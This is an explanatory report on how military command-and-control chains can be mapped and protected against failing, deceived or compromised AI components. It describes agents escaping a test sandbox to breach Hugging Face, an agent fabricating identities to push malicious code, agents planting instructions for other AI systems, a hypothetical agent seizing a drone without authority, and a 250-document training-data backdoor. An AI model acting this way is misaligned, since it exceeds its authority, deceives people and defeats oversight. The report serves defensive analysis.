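# Keeping military command and control working when its AI components fail or are compromised

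## Command and control, and where AI now sits in it

Command and control (C2) is the set of people, processes, structures, technology and data through which a commander directs forces. The work involves gathering reports, working out what they mean, choosing what to do, telling units to do it, and finding out whether it worked. Staff officers long did this by hand, with maps, radios and typed documents. Since 2017 the United States has been moving machine-learning software into one step after another, and British planners want to do the same. This software can stop working, get worse without anyone noticing, take in false information planted by an enemy, or come under an enemy's control. A headquarters that relies on it still has to make sound decisions when any of this happens.

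### What the terms mean

NATO defines command and control separately, and the UK Ministry of Defence's concept note *Developing Command and Control* (JCCN 1/25, 2025) uses the NATO wording. Command is "the authority vested in a member of the armed forces" to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is the narrower authority that a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do, or over organisations that normally answer to somebody else, and it includes the responsibility for carrying out orders. For example, a general who commands a division may also control the flights of another service's air unit for an afternoon. On this wording, software cannot hold command, because command belongs to a member of the armed forces, but it can take over the work that supports it.

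"Command and control" (C2) covers more than either word alone. The UK Ministry of Defence says C2 can be a process, a capability or a system, and lists what a commander needs from it: shared awareness, including of the purpose; resources in the right places; a running assessment of progress; and the means to notice when a plan no longer fits and change it.

*Command and Control in the Future* (Lucas, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the same ministry, uses an official definition of C2 as a "dynamic and adaptive socio-technical system". The performance of such a system depends on how people and equipment interact, so nobody can judge it from the equipment alone. For example, two headquarters might use the same report-sorting program, which wrongly discards one urgent message in a hundred. In the first, a sergeant checks the discarded messages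 every hour. The second cut the sergeant's post when the program arrived, so it is less safe even though its software is identical.

RAND has practical reasons for the label. Lucas and colleagues expect human and organisational factors to shape future C2 at least as much as new technical tools will, and they warn that each new technology can make the system more complex and so add dependencies that become critical. The ministry's note describes six degrees of integration between partners, from coexistence, where organisations only know of each other, to coalition, where they hand some authority to a single head. Over much of that range a commander has to persuade partners, and buying software does not remove that need.

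### From a report to an order, and back

The ministry's note uses the writer Christian Brose's three-step "kill chain" of understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. Most of the AI is in the first step, so three steps are too few to show where it is used. The decision chain divides the same process more finely, from incoming reports through understanding and choice to orders and feedback.

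1. Reports come in. A drone films vehicles on the far bank, a patrol radios a sighting, and a satellite image arrives an hour old. Image-recognition models already work here. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video before Project Maven, begun in 2017, gave them models that flagged objects of interest.
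2. The staff sort and combine the reports. Somebody has to settle whether three sightings are one column or three. The Maven Smart System, which the firm Palantir developed and the US government owns, brings together drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, passes on an official figure of about 6 million pages of text a day.
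3. An intelligence officer judges what the picture means: an attack, a feint, or civilians leaving. Language models, programs that read and write text, have arrived at this step. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, describes material going from Maven to Claude, a model made by the US firm Anthropic, and to other language models, which helped to pick out possible targets and to prepare one-page reports for superiors. A commander with one page in hand sees only what survived the summary.
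4. The staff draw up options: move the reserve, destroy the bridge, wait for a second look. The newest American software works here, ranking possibilities and proposing courses of action.
5. The commander chooses. US officials say that this step stays with a person.
6. The staff turn the choice into orders, and units carry them out.
7. Feedback arrives. Units report what happened, the drone looks again, and all of it re-enters the chain as fresh reports. AI is present here too. Terrill notes that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application, and News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post, has Maven analysing the results of strikes.

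Nearly everything in the list is called a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data or recommends actions while a person decides. Lucas and colleagues observe that users of such systems see a prioritised suggestion but not the training and data processing behind it. They also list unresolved concerns about explaining, tracing and validating the outputs.

A human-machine team consists of people and AI components that share a task and depend on each other's output. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the commander of US Army Cyber Command says his command's software agents work beside staff who check the agents' work every day, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more freedom. Lucas and colleagues distinguish such teams, which are meant to extend what the human operator can do, from plain automation, which would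 replace the operator. They cite a 2020 demonstration in which a physician and an AI together diagnosed skin cancer better than either did separately. That result applies only loosely to a military headquarters, because dermatologists don't face an opponent trying to distort what they see.

### What the US military has fielded

Maven has spread quickly. More than 20,000 military personnel were using it in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. A year later, Stanley put the figure above 50,000 and said the system was on its way to becoming a department-wide programme of record, which would give it a settled place in the budget. On 1 October 2026, a new licence opened it to commands across the Marine Corps, including the reserves. The Coast Guard was also pursuing it by late November, according to Harper's *Coast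 Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

Maven is also displacing older tools. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Stanley says US European Command has built a version of it to replace its previous common operational picture, the shared map of who is where. If nobody keeps the older tools running, staff lose a fallback.

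The largest test so far has been Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Terrill writes that officials told reporters Maven helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. In a statement of 14 May, Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, Stanley says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East has fallen "from weeks to hours". The two time reductions may well measure different things, but Stanley defines neither and gives no baseline for either.

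More important, the number of targets struck does not show how many the software identified correctly, and Stanley gives no error rate. The evidence in his statement therefore leaves open whether the software works, at least if that includes identifying targets correctly, even though he writes that "the question now is not whether it works".

Most of what is known about Claude's part in the campaign comes from anonymous sources. According to A News's version of a Washington Post report, sources said that Maven, with Claude built into it, generated hundreds of possible targets during the preparations, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Pentagon did not respond, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and runs an automated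 check of the legal grounds for a strike.

There is better evidence that the Pentagon used Anthropic's products at all. Several newsrooms reported it, and in the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" after a dispute over the firm's limits on military use, which implies that it had been using them (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). These accounts don't show what share of the suggestions commanders accepted or how many were mistaken. The Decoder also mentions a Georgetown University study of Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. This is closer to an outside assessment, but the finding it cites is again about throughput, in this case how much work one artillery unit could get through.

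The Agent Network reaches further into step four. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced it on 25 June 2026 in a press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The network is a set of agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, which continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology. Stanley's office leads the project. Newsroom America noted that the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November.

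According to the release, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every decision. The trade outlet MeriTalk, reporting the same launch, describes humans in "supervisory roles", which is a different job. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop actions. An officer who is formally required to approve each action could soon end up only supervising if new options arrive every few seconds. The department promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding, but its announcement includes no test results.

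Doubts about the agents emerged alongside the launch. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model can perform only so many operations for each token, the fragment of text it handles at a time. If a task needs more operations than the available tokens allow, the model cannot reliably compute the answer and will sometimes give a false one. The argument seems sound, but it does not establish which staff tasks exceed the limit, and sorting reports may often fall within it.

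In the same article, a defence intelligence official who does not work on the Agent Network raises a more mundane worry that is probably more pressing for a commander. The official says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This difficulty does not depend on any one project, since Stanley had already counted over 60,000 agents on the department's general AI platform in May.

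The U.S. Army has its own programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which it planned to validate at division scale in July 2026, before moving from prototypes to wider delivery. The trial was to be a force-on-force exercise at the National Training Center in California. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* reports that the defence firm Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for the system on 5 October, and that NGC2's data layer includes Palantir software. Palantir therefore has a part in Maven, the Agent Network and NGC2. The award is evidence that the Army wants NGC2, but a trial in which part of the system fails is needed to show whether a division can still fight with it.

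### RAND Europe's four papers

RAND Europe's work predates most of this. In 2023 and 2024, a consortium led by RAND Europe produced four papers commissioned by the UK Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, since renamed Defence Futures. *Command and Control in the Future*, RAND's summary page for the project, describes all four. The first examines what a more complex world out to 2040 will demand of C2. The second is about the "C2 enterprise", meaning all the organisations that might join an operation, many of them outside the armed forces. The third argues that defence should cultivate C2 as one capability instead of buying it as separate systems. The fourth, by Lucas and colleagues, covers the technology, people and organisation that would make this possible.

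The team based the papers on expert discussion and reading. For the fourth paper, it held internal workshops, ran targeted literature searches, took written contributions from the University of Exeter and the firm Aleph Insights, and held more workshops to settle the focus. In December 2023 the ministry's centre hosted a seminar at Shrivenham with specialists from NATO countries and Sweden, and the team revised the draft in response. The earlier papers had similar seminars. The team ran no experiments, such as switching off the software of a headquarters under load and measuring the effect. The papers are therefore good for framing the problem and for informed judgement, but they do not measure how much slower or worse a staff becomes without its tools.

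Lucas and colleagues' main conclusion is that defence will need "multiple, parallel C2 systems". They expect future operations to involve a shifting mix of partners, some of whom the military can neither command nor control. Conditions will range from permissive ones to those where an enemy jams or destroys communications. A system that suits permissive conditions will probably fail when communications are under attack, so defence needs several systems, some of them running at once. It also needs hardened communications and reversionary modes, which are prepared ways of working without a given component. Lucas and colleagues add that no supplier will deliver a "silver bullet", and that staff will need hard exercises to learn to move between modes.

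American practice appears to be heading the other way. Stanley praises Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" that serves everyone from the forward operator to the president. But RAND's parallel systems are arrangements of people and organisations as much as of software, so one data platform could in principle serve several of them. If they all draw their picture of the battle from that platform, though, they will all lose it if the platform fails.

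### The five attributes in JCCN 1/25

In September 2025 the ministry published JCCN 1/25, its own concept for C2 out to about 2030. It aims to give a common basis for developing C2 and to stop the parts of British defence from building incompatible solutions. It cites the first two RAND papers for its account of complexity and for the idea of the C2 enterprise, and its demand for "a variety of ways of operating" closely resembles RAND's call for parallel systems. The ministry set RAND's research questions, supplied the definition of C2 and hosted the seminars, so RAND's work and the concept largely reflect the same thinking, and their agreement should carry somewhat less weight.

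The note starts from the finding that existing C2 was never designed for the complexity it will face and is inadequate for a force that fights as one. It splits the problem into three challenges and derives five attributes from them.

| Attribute | Challenge it answers | What the ministry asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Acting as one force across sea, land, air, space and cyber, and with partners | Commanders with authority across all five domains; structures that staff can rearrange; working links with NATO |
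| Networked | The same | Fast data flow between sensors, deciders and the units that act; a common digital foundation; access to AI decision aids |
| Adaptable | Coping with complexity | People who know several approaches to C2 and when to use each |
| AI-enabled | The same | Tools that help people make sense of large volumes of information at machine speed; a legal and policy framework; a trained workforce |
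| Resilient | New methods of attack | Smaller, dispersed headquarters; better protection; a variety of ways of operating |

The ministry expects AI to help protect against faulty decisions and breaches of law or policy. It also says that not every part of C2 should include AI, and lists cost, energy demand, technical failure and deception among the drawbacks.

The attributes are in tension. Staff lose the decision aids they reach through the network when the network fails, so the more networked and AI-enabled C2 becomes, the more harm any lapse in resilience does. The danger is real. Stanley's testimony records Iranian drones and missiles aimed at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the first days of Epic Fury. The ministry says people must stay at the heart of C2, partly to "provide resilience where technology is degraded or lost". That works best when staff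 can see that a tool has stopped working. If a tool keeps running but is wrong, they have no cue to take over. The ministry names deception as a risk of AI, but the enabling functions it lists for the five attributes do not include spotting bad output.

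## Mapping the decision chain and the ways its AI can fail

To notice bad output, a staff has to know where AI is used in its decision chain and what that AI normally produces. This requires a map that lists each AI component's inputs, who uses its output, and what happens if that output is missing or wrong. Missing and wrong outputs need separate entries because work is delayed when an output is missing but can continue when it is wrong.

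### Drawing the map

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a workable procedure for teams of people and autonomous systems. The analyst draws the work as a diagram, with one lane for each person or machine, and marks every point where something passes between a person's lane and a machine's. At each handover, the analyst goes through a general list of failures and rewrites the relevant ones in terms of the actual job. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

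For a handover from machine to person, the general list covers how often the output is acceptable, whether the bad outputs follow a pattern, whether repeating an input gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot. It also covers how the machine handles and reports uncertainty, and whether its performance declines gradually or suddenly when the inputs are unlike those it was designed for. A second list covers the person, who may use the output as intended, stretch it beyond that purpose, abuse it or ignore it.

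Larwood and colleagues try this on a fictional airport where software recommends the landing order. One failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in the time available. They trace this failure forward to controllers who stop looking at the recommendations or accept them without understanding them, and back to unusual data or a landing order that keeps changing with small changes in the inputs.

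The method has gaps for military use. It leaves security for later work, but a military map must include it from the start because an enemy may cause the failure. The map must also cover what each component depends on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in power grids, water supply and other critical infrastructure, defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run the system. This includes data sources, labelling, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the documents a model looks things up in, the cloud provider and the channel that delivers updates. If two components use the same supplier's model, a fault in that model could disable both, which is a common-cause failure.

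Thapa and colleagues also warn about "shadow AI", tools people use at work without approval or any record. An officer who pastes patrol reports into an unapproved chatbot has added a component to the decision chain that won't appear on any purchasing list. The analyst therefore has to watch the staff work to find such components. Even the approved ones may be hard to count, because the Pentagon's general AI platform has tens of thousands of agents.

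### An example headquarters

A fictional headquarters defends a river line and receives 120 reports an hour. An AI sorter passes 20 of them to officers for decision and files the other 100. Without the sorter, the staff can read 40 reports an hour by hand. Three later stages also depend on AI. A first version of the map of this decision chain might look like this.

| Stage | Takes in | Who uses the output | If the output is missing | If the output is wrong |
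|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 120 reports an hour from patrols, drones and neighbouring units | Watch officers | Staff read 40 an hour and 80 more pile up | An urgent report sits among the 100 that nobody opens |
| Combiner | The 20 reports the sorter passes | Intelligence officer | Officers plot sightings on a map by hand | One column appears as three, or a real one disappears |
| Summariser | The combined picture | Commander | An officer writes the page, later and shorter | The page reads as well as ever but omits a doubt |
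| Option planner | The summary, plus the position and supplies of friendly units | Planning staff | Planners draft fewer options, more slowly | Every option fits an enemy who is somewhere else |

The effects in the "missing" column can be calculated. Three hours after the sorter stops, 240 reports are waiting. If the staff take them in order of arrival, the newest will wait six hours. That delay is serious, but everybody in the room knows about it. The "wrong" column is harder to fill in because the headquarters goes on working as usual during each of those failures.

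### Five failure cases

The causes behind those two columns fall into five cases, which also differ in how much the staff can see.

| Case | Cause | What the staff see |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A crash, a power cut, a broken link, enemy fire | The output stops |
| Silent degradation | The world or the data changes and the component does not keep up | Output that looks normal and is worse |
| Deceived inputs | An enemy feeds false material to a sound component | A faithful account of false reports |
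| Compromise of data, software or supplier | An enemy alters the component itself, or something it is made from | Normal output, perhaps until a chosen moment |
| An agent exceeding its orders | The agent pursues its task by means that nobody authorised | Often a finished task, with the route visible only in the logs |

Deceived inputs are also a form of compromise, since an adversary causes them. They have their own row because the remedy differs. Replacing the model with a clean copy removes tampering, but a decoy that fooled the old copy will also fool the new one.

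Any of the five failures can make a commander lose control, though only one involves an agent exceeding its orders. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They divide achieving a goal into sensing, deciding and intervening, and argue that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. By that definition, a headquarters with a false picture of the river has already lost some control, even if its orders go out on time.

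### Loss and silent degradation

Loss is the easiest case to plan for. It can have a physical cause, such as the Iranian drones and missiles aimed at Gulf data centres in 2026. Less obviously, a visible breakdown can draw attention away from a hidden one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case of this. In early July 2026, heavy activity by AI agents under test knocked out an internal software repository. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service within days. The people leading that response did not know that the agents had been using the repository as an unauthorised message board, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The repository was research infrastructure, not a decision aid, so the episode is better evidence of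 how organisations respond to outages than of how AI components stop. Still, a headquarters could easily make the same mistake if it restarted a crashed sorter to restore the flow of reports and did not find out why it had crashed.

Silent degradation is hard to document because it has no visible signs, and an armed force that discovered a case would have reasons to keep quiet. The nearest public case is a strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. It killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report on the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, which held the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data.

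Nothing here shows that a model made an error. Maven helped to pick targets in the campaign, but the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The failure may not have been silent either. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources in a CNN story who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The case shows how a record can become false while it sits untouched in a database, and how much harm that can do. It doesn't show how often military models themselves drift.

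At the river, drift might begin when the enemy starts moving troops in civilian vans. The sorter was trained on last winter's reports, in which vans did not matter, so it files the new sightings instead of sending them to the officers. If it ranks the reports and passes on the top 20 each hour, the officers will keep receiving 20 an hour no matter how poor the ranking becomes.

### Deceived inputs

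Armies have long used decoys and false radio traffic to deceive their enemies, and similar deception can also fool image-recognition models. Language models have another vulnerability, which is that they can follow text in a document as an instruction when they should treat it only as information.

Agents have already tried to exploit this weakness in other AI systems. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an agent that planted instructions where it expected automated systems to read and follow them. AISI has found no real-world harm from the attempt. OpenAI saw a related weakness in its own tests, where agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. In one case, an agent noted in its written reasoning that the task did not cover an outside company's systems, and it paused. Another agent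 then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Neither episode involved an enemy or a headquarters, but an enemy could clearly feed false information to a headquarters' AI. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a targeting aid that combines satellite images with intercepted enemy conversations and civilians' social media posts. An enemy who suspects eavesdropping can stage the conversations, and anyone can write the posts. The map should therefore note who can contribute to each input.

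### Compromise of data, software or supplier

An adversary who can reach the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers had generally assumed that this required controlling a fixed percentage of the data, which would protect the largest models because they train on so much data. A team from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

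Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The models produced gibberish when given the trigger and wrote normally without it, so a routine test that didn't include the trigger would find nothing wrong.

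The study found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that fits a finished model to a particular job. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. This result may matter more to armed forces, which are more likely to fine-tune a commercial model than to build one. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but add that nobody has studied very well how hard this would be in practice.

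For two reasons, 250 documents may not be enough to corrupt a military system. First, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. A backdoor that made the sorter discard reports about one crossing would be more complex, and it is not known whether it would need more documents. Second, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release, and in one experiment further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that research suggests hidden behaviours can persist despite standard safety measures. Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. Theirs seems the better reading, because one of the two studies they cite used smaller models and the other did not insert its backdoors during the initial training.

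The most direct military evidence on software is a memo about NGC2, the U.S. Army's new command-and-control system. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer wrote of an early version that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure", and that the Army could not control who saw what or see what users were doing. The memo recommended treating the system as a "very high risk", Mike Stone reported for Reuters. BNN Bloomberg (2025), which carried the same story, notes that Anduril had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract.

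The memo describes vulnerabilities an intruder could use but does not report an intrusion. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, the Army said it had quickly dealt with the flaws, which were found before division-level testing. By the summer of 2026, Army leaders were calling the system "ready to scale", in the words of the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. In that article, the Army's vice chief of staff describes the July trial as a test of decision speed. A system can be fast even if nobody has been able to verify it, so the trial does little to address the memo's main complaint.

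Discovering a compromise is itself damaging. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an earlier policy brief that such a discovery could make leaders doubt other critical capabilities and, if war seemed imminent, push them towards deliberate escalation. On a smaller scale, a staff that finds the sorter has been dropping one kind of report must work out how many of last week's decisions depended on the sorter and what else came from the same supplier.

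### Agents that exceed their orders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on cybersecurity tasks with some safeguards reduced. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* summarises an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents had left roughly 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The agents were trying to pass the test, and OpenAI says that no human directed their actions.

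A security adviser quoted by TechCentral.ie attributes the incident to about 200 impossible tasks, on which the agents bypassed their constraints when they should have failed gracefully. OpenAI's figures partly support this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But OpenAI also blames its own training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching answers in unintended ways.

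AISI's evidence favours the wider explanation. In late July it ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Some of the runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed, but agents also acted outside the permitted scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

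Ten runs in 122 should not be read as an 8% failure rate, because AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safety filters, and nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

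There were warning signs in both cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, that responders traced it to the message board, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test as it ran, but its general security monitoring detected odd network traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. AISI then stopped everything within an hour.

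Suppose the river headquarters turns its option planner into an agent and tells it to confirm the position of the enemy's bridging unit by six in the morning. No available sensor covers the area. The agent has access to a neighbouring division's drone schedule for a different purpose, and it redirects a drone that its own headquarters has no authority over. The staff see a confirmed position on time, but the neighbouring division now has a gap in its coverage and doesn't know why.

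### How far the civilian evidence carries

The poisoning study and the two agent incidents show that these failures can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in a military headquarters.

The two settings are in some ways more alike than they look. Military decision aids rely partly on commercial models. Maven, for example, reportedly relies on Claude. Planners also cannot assume that civilian safety filters will be in place, since armed forces may want some of them removed.

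The best counterargument is that military networks are closed. An agent that cannot reach the public internet cannot harass a software maintainer, and an outsider will find it harder to slip documents into a classified training set than onto a public web page. This protection is real, but OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access either. The language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned are very different from a small sorter trained on a few thousand military reports, so their result does not show whether the sorter would be easier or harder to corrupt.

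Evidence about defences probably transfers less well to a military headquarters than evidence about failures. According to Thapa and colleagues, security research assumes offline evaluation, transparent models and controlled tests, while operators run their systems continuously, with components they cannot inspect, old equipment and very little time to intervene. A headquarters under attack has all of these difficulties at once. It also has an opponent who studies it for months, which neither the OpenAI nor the AISI test included. Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that researchers have observed these technical failures in experiments and that the failures "could plausibly" affect military operations. That is enough to include each failure here, but not to estimate its probability.

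### How an early error comes to look like agreement

An error at the first stage does the most damage, because the later stages work from it. Suppose a drone operator reports vehicles near the northern crossing. A patrol has seen the same vehicles up close and reports that they are farm lorries leaving a village. The sorter passes on the drone report and two messages from other units that repeat it, but leaves the patrol's report among the 100 it does not pass on. The combiner marks an enemy column. The summariser writes that three reports place a column in the north, and the planner offers three options, all of which send the reserve there.

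The intelligence officer checks the summary against the map and finds that they match. The planning staff notice that all three options point the same way. Everything they have compared comes from one drone operator's sighting, so the agreement doesn't confirm that the sighting is correct, even though it feels as if it does.

Suppose the staff initially see a 50% chance that a column exists, and a report of one is four times as likely if it exists as if it does not. One report raises the probability to 80%. Three independent reports each multiply the odds by four, bringing them to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability stays at 80%. Staff who treat all three as independent will think they have a 1.5% chance of being wrong when the chance is 20%.

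Human reviewers don't solve this if they see the same material. Semafor writes that in the Minab case, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed that there was a school. Reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless somebody compared current images with older ones. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue more generally that decision aids shape the choice before it reaches the person. Approval from a reviewer in that position adds no evidence that the target is valid. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the problem worse, but a fully alert reviewer could fail in the same way.

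Errors also take longer to correct when other tools reuse them. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on a corrupted source and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. Other tools then use the same bad information, so the operator has to find and correct it in several places. At the river, someone may eventually read the patrol's report and delete the column from the map, but the planner may still hold options drawn up against it.

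Larwood and colleagues observe that the design of a chain can damp or amplify an error. If a warning light flickers because a reading hovers around its threshold, a later stage that waits for a clear change will filter out the flicker, while another sensitive stage may make it worse. Waiting for a clear change will not stop a steady error, such as the false column. To catch that, staff must be able to trace each output back to the original reports, so the map should show whether each handover preserves that trail. In the example, the trail breaks at the summariser, which turns one sighting and two echoes into "three reports".

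### What an availability figure leaves out

Engineers often measure reliability by availability, the share of time a system is running. Each of the headquarters' four AI-dependent stages is available 98% of the time. If the chain needs all four and they fail independently, with no shared cause, its availability is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 92.2%. The chain is then down for nearly two hours a day on average, compared with about half an hour for any single stage.

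Recorded availability falls only when a stage stops running, so a stage that runs but produces bad output still counts as available. Suppose a stage works for 49 hours, fails visibly, and needs one hour of repair. It is available for 49 hours in every 50, or 98% of the time. If the same fault is silent and the staff take 24 hours to notice it before the one-hour repair, the stage gives sound output for 49 hours in every 74, or 66% of the time. Its recorded availability nevertheless rises to 98.6%, because it runs for 73 of those 74 hours.

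If all four stages behaved like this and failed independently, the whole chain would be sound only 19% of the time. Cutting the time to notice a fault from 24 hours to three would raise that to 73%, even if the components failed just as often. The numbers are made up, but they show why the speed of detection can matter more than a supplier's advertised reliability.

Even a corrected average is valid only if failures occur at random. An enemy who has planted a backdoor in the sorter has every reason to leave it unused for months, while the sorter builds up an excellent record, and then trigger it on the night of the crossing.

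## Matching AI systems to command tasks

A headquarters can most reliably avoid AI failures by leaving AI out of the decision chain, so it needs a way to tell which tasks suit which software, preferably before buying any. RAND developed such a method for the US Air Force. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) describes how to rate the task and the software separately, compare the two, and choose measures of success before building and testing.

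### Rating the task and the software

An analyst rates the task from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics, where 4 is always the hardest case. Each characteristic has its own scale. For tempo, 0 means staff have weeks to respond, 2 means hours and 4 means seconds.

| Characteristic | What a high rating means | Capabilities the software then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | Staff must respond in minutes or seconds | Computational efficiency, soundness, robustness, assuredness |
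| Rate of environment change | Past tactics and learning soon go out of date | Computational efficiency, data efficiency, robustness, learning |
| Problem complexity | There are very many possible situations and actions | Computational efficiency, data efficiency, robustness, learning, explainability, assuredness |
| Reducibility | The task won't split into simpler parts | Assuredness |
| Data availability | Little representative data exists for training and testing | Data efficiency, robustness, learning, assuredness |
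| Clutter and noise | Other signals, or enemy concealment, hide the ones that matter | Robustness, learning, assuredness |
| Stochasticity of outcomes | The same action can have different results | Robustness, assuredness |
| Clarity of goals | It is hard to say what a good result would be | Robustness, learning, explainability |
| Incompleteness of information | Much about the situation and the enemy's intent is unknown | Data efficiency, robustness, learning, explainability |
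| Operational risks and benefits | Lives, equipment or the mission depend on the result | Soundness, optimality, robustness, explainability, assuredness |

The analyst then rates the software from 0 to 4 on the eight capabilities in the last column:

- Computational efficiency: the time and memory it needs grow slowly as the problem gets bigger.
- Data efficiency: it needs little training data.
- Soundness: it returns only valid answers, such as plans that the units can actually carry out.
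- Optimality: its answers come close to the best possible one.
- Robustness: it gives reasonable output, or gets worse gradually, in circumstances nobody anticipated.
- Learning: it improves with training or experience.
- Explainability: an expert can understand why it produced a given output.
- Assuredness: an expert can establish that it works as intended.

Walsh and colleagues linked characteristics to capabilities by having a panel of 49 AI researchers rate all 80 combinations on a nine-point scale, read each other's reasons, and rate them again. The panel judged 36 combinations extremely important, including robustness for nine of the ten characteristics and assuredness for seven. It judged optimality extremely important for only one, because many panellists thought the best possible answer cannot be found in a real operation or is meaningless when the goals are vague.

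Only 25 of the 49 panellists completed the final round. The number of combinations they disagreed on fell from eight to three, but this may partly reflect people dropping out. Panellists also disagreed about whether explanations are useful when tempo is high, which matters in a command post but doesn't show in the medians. Some wanted explanations so that people would trust the output, while others thought nobody would have time to read them.

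### What the score means

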